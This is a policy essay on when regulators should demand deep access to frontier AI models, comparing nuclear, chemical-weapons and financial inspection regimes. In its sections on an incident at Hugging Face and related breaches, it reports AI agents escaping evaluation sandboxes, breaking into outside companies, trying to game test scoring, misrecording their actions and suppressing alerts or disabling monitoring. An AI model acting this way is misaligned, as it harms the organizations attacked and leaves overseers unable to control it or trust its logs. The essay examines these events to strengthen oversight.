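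On September 29, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other, while Johnson called the commitments voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

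The promised audits don't give the government a right to examine a model. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor who sees only what the company provides, and the government couldn't fine it for choosing a narrow audit. But the FTC could investigate a company for deception if it told customers that independent auditors had checked its controls when they hadn't.

The administration soon wanted more than promises. In early October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as a co-chair. Within days, it announced what Curi describes as an industry-wide mandate for companies to report and fix incidents immediately. It is unclear what law would let the task force punish a company that didn't comply.

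### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer may resist access because it doubts the government's motives. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

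Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the two designations rested on different laws, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

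The government argued, and the majority accepted, that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The argument is serious because if the military builds its systems around a model that the supplier can change or restrict, a disagreement with the supplier could leave troops without a tool they depend on. Elected officials can also reasonably object to a contractor deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. But the Pentagon could have avoided that dependence by buying from another supplier, and the designation went further by marking the company as a danger.

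The same argument could support a demand for weights, since a government with its own copy would depend less on the supplier. It would then be seeking control of the model, even if it had no evidence that the model was dangerous. A law that allows officials to take whatever is "necessary" for testing could let them take the weights to gain control and describe it as testing.

The evidence that the FTC's investigation is part of the same conflict is weak. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for its executives' testimony appeared to confirm this. The demand arrived on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors. But OpenAI had received the same kind of document demand, and people at other companies also had to testify. Models from both companies had also broken into other organizations'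 systems, which might have led any consumer protection agency to ask questions.

A company that suspects retaliation can ask a court to block a demand. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), which concerned a tax investigation, the Supreme Court said judges should not enforce a summons meant to harass someone or to apply pressure in an unrelated dispute. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

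But motives are hard to prove, especially when an agency needs so little reason to investigate. A written statement of the facts behind a demand would help a judge tell a genuine inquiry from a pretext, and would help an agency defend a well-founded demand. When an agency seeks access to weights, the judge should review that statement before the developer hands anything over, because a later ruling can't make a leaked model secret again.

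## What triggers intrusive inspections in arms control and finance?

Neither European nor American authorities appear to have forced deep access to a frontier model yet, so nobody knows how their powers would work in practice. Arms inspectors and financial regulators have decades of experience with comparable powers. They use some every week and have never used others. The amount of evidence the rules require explains only part of this difference.

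### Special inspections and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Under its standard agreement (INFCIRC/153), a country declares its material and the agency inspects the declared sites. For further access, the agency needs a special inspection, which it can seek if it considers the country's information "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities", as quoted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

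Formally, using that trigger doesn't accuse the country of anything. The agency must first consult the country and agree with it on access to additional locations. If they can't agree, the agency's board of member states can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the country to allow it without delay. The safeguards agreement sets no deadline in hours or days.

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had extracted a small quantity of plutonium from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the leftover waste. The mix of isotopes (variants of an element with different masses) in each depends on the fuel's history in the reactor, so samples from a single operation should match, but these didn't. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown inspectors. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans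 Blix, who led the agency, compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves from different pairs. The analysis suggested that there had been several operations, but inspectors couldn't tell from it whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The samples raised a question but did not show where to look for the answer. Satellite pictures supplied by another country suggested two sites. Officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-story building with military equipment in it, but pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other, someone had covered an apparent waste store with earth, removed the road and planted trees. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste.

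The agency first asked for an informal visit, because it thought North Korea would find that easier to accept. It formally requested a special inspection on February 9, 1993, about seven months after the mismatch appeared. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected that the agency had relied on another country's information. On March 12 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement with the agency and reported the breach to the UN Security Council.

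North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, one day before it was due to take effect, according to WISE, an antinuclear group. But North Korea still didn't open the two sites. In March 1994, it also stopped inspectors from finishing agreed work at the declared plant where it had extracted the plutonium, the IAEA reported that year. It left the treaty for good in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

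The request didn't get the inspectors in, even though they had strong evidence and had tried less intrusive methods first. But it forced North Korea to refuse openly, and the board could act on that refusal without knowing what was underground.

The Carnegie Endowment (2009) found only one other use of the power in public records. In 1992, Romania asked to be inspected to show that it had given up the nuclear weapons program of its fallen dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. The Belfer Center also counts two attempts in total. Carnegie argued that the North Korean crisis had left the agency hesitant to ask again, even where it should have, and urged it to do so in Syria. The agency appears not to have made such a request since, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011 without one.

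### Complementary access

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons program, which yearly inspections of its declared sites had almost completely missed. In response, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that voluntarily accept it give inspectors "complementary access" to more places at short notice (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*).

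The threshold is lower than for a special inspection, and it depends on the location. Around declared nuclear material, inspectors can go in just to confirm that nothing undeclared is there. Elsewhere, they must have a question about whether the country's declaration is correct and complete. They normally have to let the country explain first, and they may not draw conclusions until it has had that chance. They give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours for some visits to declared facilities. Once inside, they can wipe surfaces and have a laboratory test the samples for traces of nuclear material.

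By June 30, 2025, 144 countries had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency uses complementary access more than a hundred times in a typical year. Private companies are subject to it too. Under its rules, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asks a site for consent and seeks an administrative warrant if it doesn't get consent within four hours.

In Iran, these visits found evidence that routine inspections had not. The IAEA sent Iran questions in 2019 about possible undeclared material at four locations, and inspected three of them in 2019 and 2020 (IAEA, 2025). It later told its board that it had found man-made uranium particles at all three.

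Iran then stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, according to another IAEA report (2025). Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran still hadn't let inspectors into those sites by November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The low trigger worked while Iran was willing to be bound by it. If a country refuses complementary access, the agency's next step is to call for a special inspection, but North Korea refused one.

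### Why nobody has used challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, seems to grant a much stronger power. Any member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member country, which can't refuse. The convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article requires the requesting country to describe its concern about a possible breach and supply the information behind it, but sets no minimum probability of a breach.

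The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

The accused country can have five days between the notice and the inspection. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border or airport. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, it then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, or less if it has declared the facility. Inspectors may watch the exits and check vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

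During the visit, "managed access" protects secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspected country may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned or controlled chemicals, so that the tests don't reveal the recipe for a legal product. It can also have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable.

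No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the convention's first five years, the US repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never used the procedure. After the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people, the US, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to "establish a precedent" for such inspections.

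A country that asks has to accuse another government in front of the whole membership, and may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish or dishonest, and the accused country can point to a clean result. If the council concludes that the request was an abuse, it also has to consider whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose a country gains *b* if inspectors find a violation and loses *c* if they don't. It believes there is a probability *p* that the other country is cheating, and a probability *d* that inspectors would catch a cheat. Asking is worthwhile only if

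*p* × *d* × *b* > (1 − *p* × *d*) × *c*, which means *p* > *c* / (*d* × (*b* + *c*))

If a failed inspection does as much harm as a successful one does good, and five days of cleaning up leave inspectors a 50% chance of finding anything, the confidence threshold for requesting an inspection is 100%. The country should then never ask, however sure it is. If the harm is only a ninth of the benefit, the threshold falls to 20%, although the convention's legal standard is the same in both cases.

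Some treaties that ban nuclear weapons from whole regions also let one member complain about another and bring in the IAEA to investigate. No member had used these procedures by September 2025, according to the *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025).

### Thirty votes for a nuclear test inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 reverses the voting rule. A country that suspects a secret nuclear explosion can request an on-site inspection, but 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council have to vote for it. The council has 96 hours to decide, and the inspectors should reach the country within six days of the request. They would work under managed access, which means the inspected country could close off limited areas.

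Under this rule, 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining or staying away, while under the chemical weapons rule, 11 members can ensure that an inspection goes ahead by doing the same. If an authority needed a committee's approval to examine a model, there would be the same choice between voting rules, and it would matter most when members were undecided or under pressure from a developer.

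The evidence for an inspection request may come from a neutral source, a worldwide network of stations that monitors continuously for explosions, whether or not anyone is under suspicion. Under the treaty text published by Justice Canada, technical staff may enter the stations to check equipment and communication links. Countries can also submit their own intelligence if they obtained it lawfully.

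The treaty isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the US, haven't. Nobody knows how often its members would have voted for an inspection.

### Skilled-person reviews in British finance

British financial regulators routinely use section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) order a bank, insurer or other firm to provide a report by a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, has the same power.

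The regulator must reasonably need the information for its work, but it doesn't have to suspect that the firm has broken a rule. The FCA uses these reviews to find out how serious a problem is, to keep track of a known risk, to prevent harm and to check that problems have been fixed. It can approve an expert whom the firm hires, or appoint one itself. Either way, the firm pays and has to cooperate. The regulator sets the scope and the deadline, and a review often takes months. An expert or official who discloses the firm's confidential information without legal permission commits a crime.

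The FCA has ordered dozens of these reviews in a typical year. They are one of several powers, and the FCA must show more to use the more intrusive ones. It can appoint investigators, who can compel people to answer questions, if there are "circumstances suggesting" certain offenses. To search a building, it needs a warrant from a magistrate, who must find reasonable grounds. A review may embarrass a firm, but customers and competitors can't infer from the order alone that the firm has done anything wrong.

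An innocent firm has to pay for its own examination, which raises a fairness problem. A frontier developer can afford this more easily than a small broker, but may object more strongly to an outside consultant learning its methods.

### Does the accusation explain the difference?

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Time to entry | Protection of secrets | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special inspection | Inadequate information | The IAEA, then its board if the country disagrees | No fixed deadline | Arrangements agreed with the country | Two known cases, one at the country's own request |
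| Complementary access | A routine check, or a question about the declaration | The IAEA | Usually 24 hours after notice | Managed access | More than a hundred times in a typical year |
| Challenge inspection | Another country's concern about a breach | The accuser, unless three quarters of the council object | Up to about five days after a minimum-notice warning | Covers, logged-off computers, limited analysis | Never |
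| Test-ban inspection | Signs of a possible nuclear explosion | 30 of 51 council members | Team arrives within six days of the request | Managed access and closed areas | Treaty not in force |
| Skilled-person review | The regulator needs information | The regulator | The regulator sets the timetable | Confidentiality backed by criminal law | Dozens of times in a typical year |

The pattern suggests that a power may go unused if invoking it amounts to a serious accusation, though there are other good explanations.

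One possible explanation for why no country has demanded a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty is that milder methods worked. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the organization that runs the treaty used informal clarifications, technical assistance and council decisions with specific targets to deal with members that fell short. That may well explain why nobody demanded an inspection over a late or incomplete declaration. It is less convincing for Syria, where chemical attacks continued for years after the country joined in 2013. Challenge inspections may also have deterred violations without anyone using them, but no one can measure how many.

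The raw numbers also make the contrast look larger than it is, because the FCA supervises roughly 40,000 firms and the chemical weapons treaty has only 193 members. If the FCA orders 60 reviews a year, it examines about one firm in 670 each year. At that rate, the treaty's members would have had about eight challenge inspections in 29 years. They have had none, so there is still a clear gap, but it is much smaller than the gap between zero and dozens a year.

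The inspector's power over the inspected party also matters. A government that demands to inspect another government can expect a demand in return, whereas a bank can't order a review of the FCA. An AI authority would have the same advantage as a financial regulator when dealing with a developer in its own country. The European Commission may have less of an advantage over an American developer if Washington treats the demand as a dispute between governments.

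The IAEA provides the best comparison because it has used both special inspections and complementary access powers on many of the same countries. It has sought special inspections twice and complementary access thousands of times. The comparison is imperfect because countries chose whether to accept the protocol that allows complementary access, and many of the visits are routine checks that nobody would have requested as special inspections.

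The comparison also shows that mild wording isn't enough to keep a request for access from being an accusation. The trigger for special inspections, "not adequate", is about as mild as a trigger can be. Requesting one became an accusation because the agency kept special inspections for emergencies, so a request implied that there was one. Complementary access can be unremarkable because the agency requests it all the time, often from countries it doesn't suspect.

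The EU could face the same problem. Its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model for compliance when earlier information is "insufficient", which is nearly the same trigger as the IAEA's. The Commission has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to call it unused. But if it first demands access after a disaster and doesn't do so again for years, developers and investors will treat each demand as an accusation. Small, regular demands to several developers would make that less likely, much as stationing inspectors at nuclear plants and in banks has made their presence routine.

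### What changes when the site is a model

Nuclear material is hard to remove completely. Uranium particles can stay in soil and on surfaces after a clean-up, and tons of waste have to be moved to another place. Inspectors can therefore give a day's notice and still find evidence. A developer with a day's notice could copy a model's weights to another site and wipe the originals, and inspectors wouldn't detect the transfer by watching the exits for trucks.

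Copying can also help the authority. A developer can keep a copy of a model as evidence while the original stays in use, which is impossible with a chemical plant. The authority could freeze the developer's models and logs and demand hashes of them within the hour. The developer then could not swap the evidence unnoticed, even if the two sides argued about access for weeks. A freeze would still miss any model that the developer failed to list.

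Some methods for protecting secrets carry over to AI better than others. Inspectors can investigate a factory with its computers logged off, but they can't examine an AI model that way because the computers hold it. A laboratory can be limited to reporting whether a banned chemical is present, and a secure enclave can similarly release only an agreed result about a model.

Inspection also poses a greater risk to an AI developer, because an examiner who leaves with the weights has the whole model, while an IAEA inspector leaves with a few wipe samples that are no use for building a reactor. The record of complementary access is therefore a good argument for letting examiners in on a low threshold when the weights stay in place. It offers little support for letting them take a copy on the same threshold, because nuclear inspectors have never had to ask for anything comparable.

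## Which kinds of evidence should raise suspicion?

An authority may suspect that a model is dangerous, that its developer is hiding something, or both, and it needs different evidence for each. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that the models could attack a real company, but OpenAI and the state of California still dispute whether the company concealed anything. A developer may also have failed to notice a danger, which can look much the same from outside as hiding it.

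| Evidence | What it may show about the model | What it may show about concealment | How it can mislead | What it gives reason to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world incident | It can do this kind of harm | Little by itself | The test setup may have provoked it | Logs, transcripts and the version of the model involved |
| Outside test that contradicts a developer's claim | It behaves worse than the developer said | The claim may be knowingly false | Different versions, settings or scoring | The developer's own results and transcripts |
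| Conflict between internal and public records | Depends on the records | A strong sign, if staff knew of the conflict | Different definitions or dates | Both sets of records, and messages about what to publish |
| Staff report | Sometimes a specific danger | Often who knew what, and when | A partial view, or a grudge | The documents and people named in the report |
| Refusal or obstruction | Nothing | Little if the developer gives good reasons, a lot if it destroys records | Lawful objections | The withheld material |
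| Unexplained jump in capability | A new ability, or cheating on the test | Possibly undisclosed data or methods | Ordinary progress | Test transcripts and training records |
| Size or capability alone | How much harm is possible | Nothing | Models of similar size can behave differently | Whatever routine checks cover |

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26.

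| Date in 2026 | What people knew | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent use an unauthorized message board and reach the internet | None |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | None |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations | None, though OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw |
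| July 13 | Hugging Face shut the intruders out, and OpenAI didn't know they were its agents | None |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | None |
| July 19–21 | A new alert led OpenAI to compare evidence with Hugging Face and announce its own role | Hugging Face and hired security advisers worked with OpenAI |
| July 29–August 16 | METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior | Six days on site, by agreement |
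| September 30 | California had opened a formal investigation | A subpoena |
| November 16 | California knew of more than 80 incidents | A lawsuit, which could lead to discovery |

The early warnings are evidence about OpenAI's oversight as well as its models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided after the June 27 alert that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or its significance. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

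The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would be more than carelessness, because it would mean OpenAI knew about the danger and carried on. To find out which happened, an examiner would need the records of the June alert and of the approval to restart the evaluations on July 7, along with the messages among the staff who handled the alert.

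Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. California says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to the technical report, the July 19 alert concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. The announcement and California's account each leave out part of this, but neither omission proves an intent to deceive.

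### What METR's investigators could and couldn't examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood carried out the investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behavior.

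The original plan was two days on site. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually shared a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators also received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyze the material.

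They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation scored them, so they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its target programs. That helps explain the agents' behavior but is only partly reassuring, because agents in ordinary use will sometimes get impossible tasks too.

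In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately misrecorded actions. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, an authority can't assume that a developer's logs are accurate just because no employee has altered them. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI later reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

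The investigators couldn't query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible way to handle a model that had just attacked another company, and it preserved the evidence. But it also meant nobody could rerun the model under different conditions to see what would have changed its behavior.

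OpenAI was allowed to redact non-public information, and it removed some details of how the model was trained and used. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. The AI agents that helped analyze the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

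The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and 13, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI concealed a danger. An authority could use it to justify demanding the missing material, starting with the training records and a controlled way to run the model.

### What outsiders would have missed

Hugging Face could tell from its own systems that an AI agent had attacked it. It said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting, Cyber Daily reported. During its investigation, it had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI. By July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had published a seven-point update, according to Fortune (2026).

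Outsiders needed OpenAI's internal records to learn about the May and June warnings and the decision to let the evaluation continue. They also needed them to establish which models were involved, how many agents had cooperated, and what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI first said the models had broken in to get test solutions, but the transcripts showed that most had focused more on how the scoring worked. An authority trying to prevent another attack needs to know this, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

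The attack on OpenAI's own systems would also have been hard to detect from outside. In July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In August, it reported that a different internal model, from the same family as its next model, Astra, had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services on July 19. The two statements are consistent because neither model was meant for release. But someone who had read only the July statement would have had little reason to ask about other models in Astra's family.

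### Should a self-reported incident count the same as a discovered one?

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day after finding signs that Claude may have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three cases where its models had gained access to outside organizations' systems. It notified the organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30.

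The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies them as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and reports that all three wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. The earliest incident happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months.

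*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed either. Without Anthropic's review, the public might never have learned of those two incidents. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of making the connection, but by then the victim had announced the attack and was already investigating. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore better evidence of candor, although the three-month delay is also evidence of weak monitoring.

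An incident should count equally as evidence that a model is dangerous, whoever reports it, because a break-in is just as harmful when the developer admits to it as when a victim discovers it. In both cases an examiner has reason to see the transcripts, the test setup and the version of the model involved. Who reports the incident does matter when judging whether the developer concealed it. A prompt and complete report is a reason to trust the developer about that incident. If someone else discovers it, an authority should ask whether the developer knew and, if so, why it said nothing.

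The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it looks for them. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its three incidents in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If another developer had the same rate of incidents but checked only 10,000 runs, it would have about an 81% chance of finding none. An authority that compares companies by their reported incidents would then favor the one that had checked fewer runs. It should ask how many runs each company checked and how it checked them.

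### How to avoid punishing developers for reporting

If reporting an incident brings investigators into the building, a developer may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose that the access that follows a report costs the developer *r*, that the consequences of being caught hiding an incident cost *d*, and that there is a probability *q* that someone discovers a hidden incident. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

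*r* < *q* × *d*

If one victim in three notices an attack, as in Anthropic's cases, and can trace it to the developer, *q* is about one third. Being caught must then harm the developer more than three times as much as reporting would. If victims who notice can trace the attack only half the time, it must do more than six times as much harm. Three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and companies also report for other reasons, such as conscience or fear of a leak. But the calculation suggests that an authority shouldn't respond to an honest report as harshly as to a cover-up.

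An authority can lower *r* by limiting the examination to the reported incident unless it finds evidence of something wider. It can raise *d* by penalizing developers that hide incidents. Raising *q* may be the most useful, because larger penalties do little if nobody finds out about a hidden incident. According to The Decoder, METR proposed soon after the Hugging Face attack that companies systematically log incidents in which their agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. If examiners also checked samples of the transcripts against the log, a developer would find it harder to leave something out.

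If companies that report problems get milder treatment, some could abuse it. A developer might try to qualify by sending a vague paragraph about "unexpected network activity" while withholding the details. A developer should get milder treatment only if it reports soon after discovering the problem, preserves the records and answers follow-up questions.

Investigators who come in at a company's invitation have a similar problem. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell how the report would have read if the law had required OpenAI to let them in.

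### When public and internal records conflict

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. If both numbers count the same kind of incident, OpenAI left at least 54 incidents, or two thirds of the total, undisclosed to the public.

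This would be strong evidence that OpenAI's public account was incomplete, but not yet that the company concealed anything. It may have published only the incidents that affected other organizations, or may have found more after it published its list. The 80 incidents could include an agent that opened a forbidden web page as well as one that stole a password. OpenAI also gave the higher number to the state, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were determined to hide it.

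An examiner could resolve much of this with the incident log, the definitions staff used and the date they discovered each case. Messages about what to publish would be the most revealing records. If staff left out 50 minor incidents under a rule they had written in advance, the gap mostly reflects their definitions. But if they changed the rule after seeing which incidents it would include, an authority would have good reason to examine their other public claims too.

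Developers' descriptions of their models can also change. OpenAI first called the main model in the attack "pre-release", then said a week later that it was an internal prototype "never intended for public release". This may be a simple correction, but the company's plans for the model could affect which laws apply, so an authority should look for planning documents written before the attack. It should also ask whether the prototype produced training data for later models, a question METR's investigators couldn't examine.

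### What a difference between models can support

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top three models and the bottom two is too large to dismiss, but smaller gaps are harder to interpret. If every scenario had the same number of runs, always cheating in one scenario would add 4 percentage points to a model's rate. That alone could account for the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, so the gap might disappear with a slightly different choice of scenarios.

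The rates don't explain why one model cheats more than another. A developer may have accidentally rewarded cheating during training, or a more capable model may have found loopholes that others missed. A model with a low rate may be more honest, or better at recognizing a test. The company's general attitude to safety can't be the whole explanation, because Google made both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon.

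A high cheating rate is a good reason to ask the developer for its own cheating tests and the relevant training records. It is evidence of concealment only if it conflicts with something the developer said. Suppose a company announced that its model cheated in 2% of internal tests, and outsiders then found a rate of 50%. An authority should first check whether both sets of tests used the same model version, tools and definition of cheating. If they did, the authority would have grounds to demand the full transcripts of the company's tests.

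A low rate doesn't clear a developer of suspicion either. OpenAI has the best result in the table, yet an internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Jumps in capability, and size alone

A sudden improvement on a dangerous task may mean a model has a new ability and the developer's safeguards are out of date. It may also mean the developer used data or methods it hasn't disclosed. But AI has improved so quickly in 2026 that a jump outsiders can't explain may be ordinary to the developer.

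A surprisingly high score may also mean that the model cheated. OpenAI's agents worked out the expected answers to their hacking tasks within hours, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting them. The agents didn't do so because they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had found the answers. If they had, the score would have looked like a remarkable leap in hacking ability. An examiner should therefore read the test transcripts before demanding anything more intrusive. If the transcripts show real solutions, the training records are the next place to look.

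Size is even weaker evidence. OpenAI describes its internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI may also have run many more copies of the internal model in those tests, so the comparison isn't a fair experiment, but a rule based only on computing power would have treated the two models much the same.

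An authority can use size and general capability to help decide which developers should face routine checks, but neither is a reason to suspect a particular developer.

### When a refusal is suspicious

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The EU and the FTC also sent OpenAI questions in October.

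Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days after serving the subpoena, accusing it of obstruction. The state says the company had handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

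Companies often argue for weeks about what a subpoena covers, so the delay alone proves little. The comparison with METR is more troubling, because OpenAI had given METR's investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts by mid-August. If the state's account is right, OpenAI can't easily argue that collecting such records would take too long. It might still reasonably worry about how the state would use them. OpenAI had agreed to METR's questions in advance and could redact METR's report, whereas the state could use the transcripts against OpenAI in court.

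A refusal should raise suspicion only if an innocent developer would probably have agreed to the request. Suppose an authority asks ten developers for copies of their weights and all ten refuse. The authority can't tell from this which of them has something to hide, because any company would want to protect its most valuable secret. If the authority instead asks for a count of recent incidents and nine developers answer within a week, the tenth's failure to answer is more suspicious.

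Treating every refusal as a sign of guilt would also discourage developers from using their legal rights. A developer might have to reveal its customers' private data or its lawyers' advice to avoid looking guilty, and an authority could demand far more than it needed. The developer should be able to object without penalty if it gives specific reasons, preserves the material and suggests another way to answer the authority's question. A judge or neutral expert could then review the disputed records privately.

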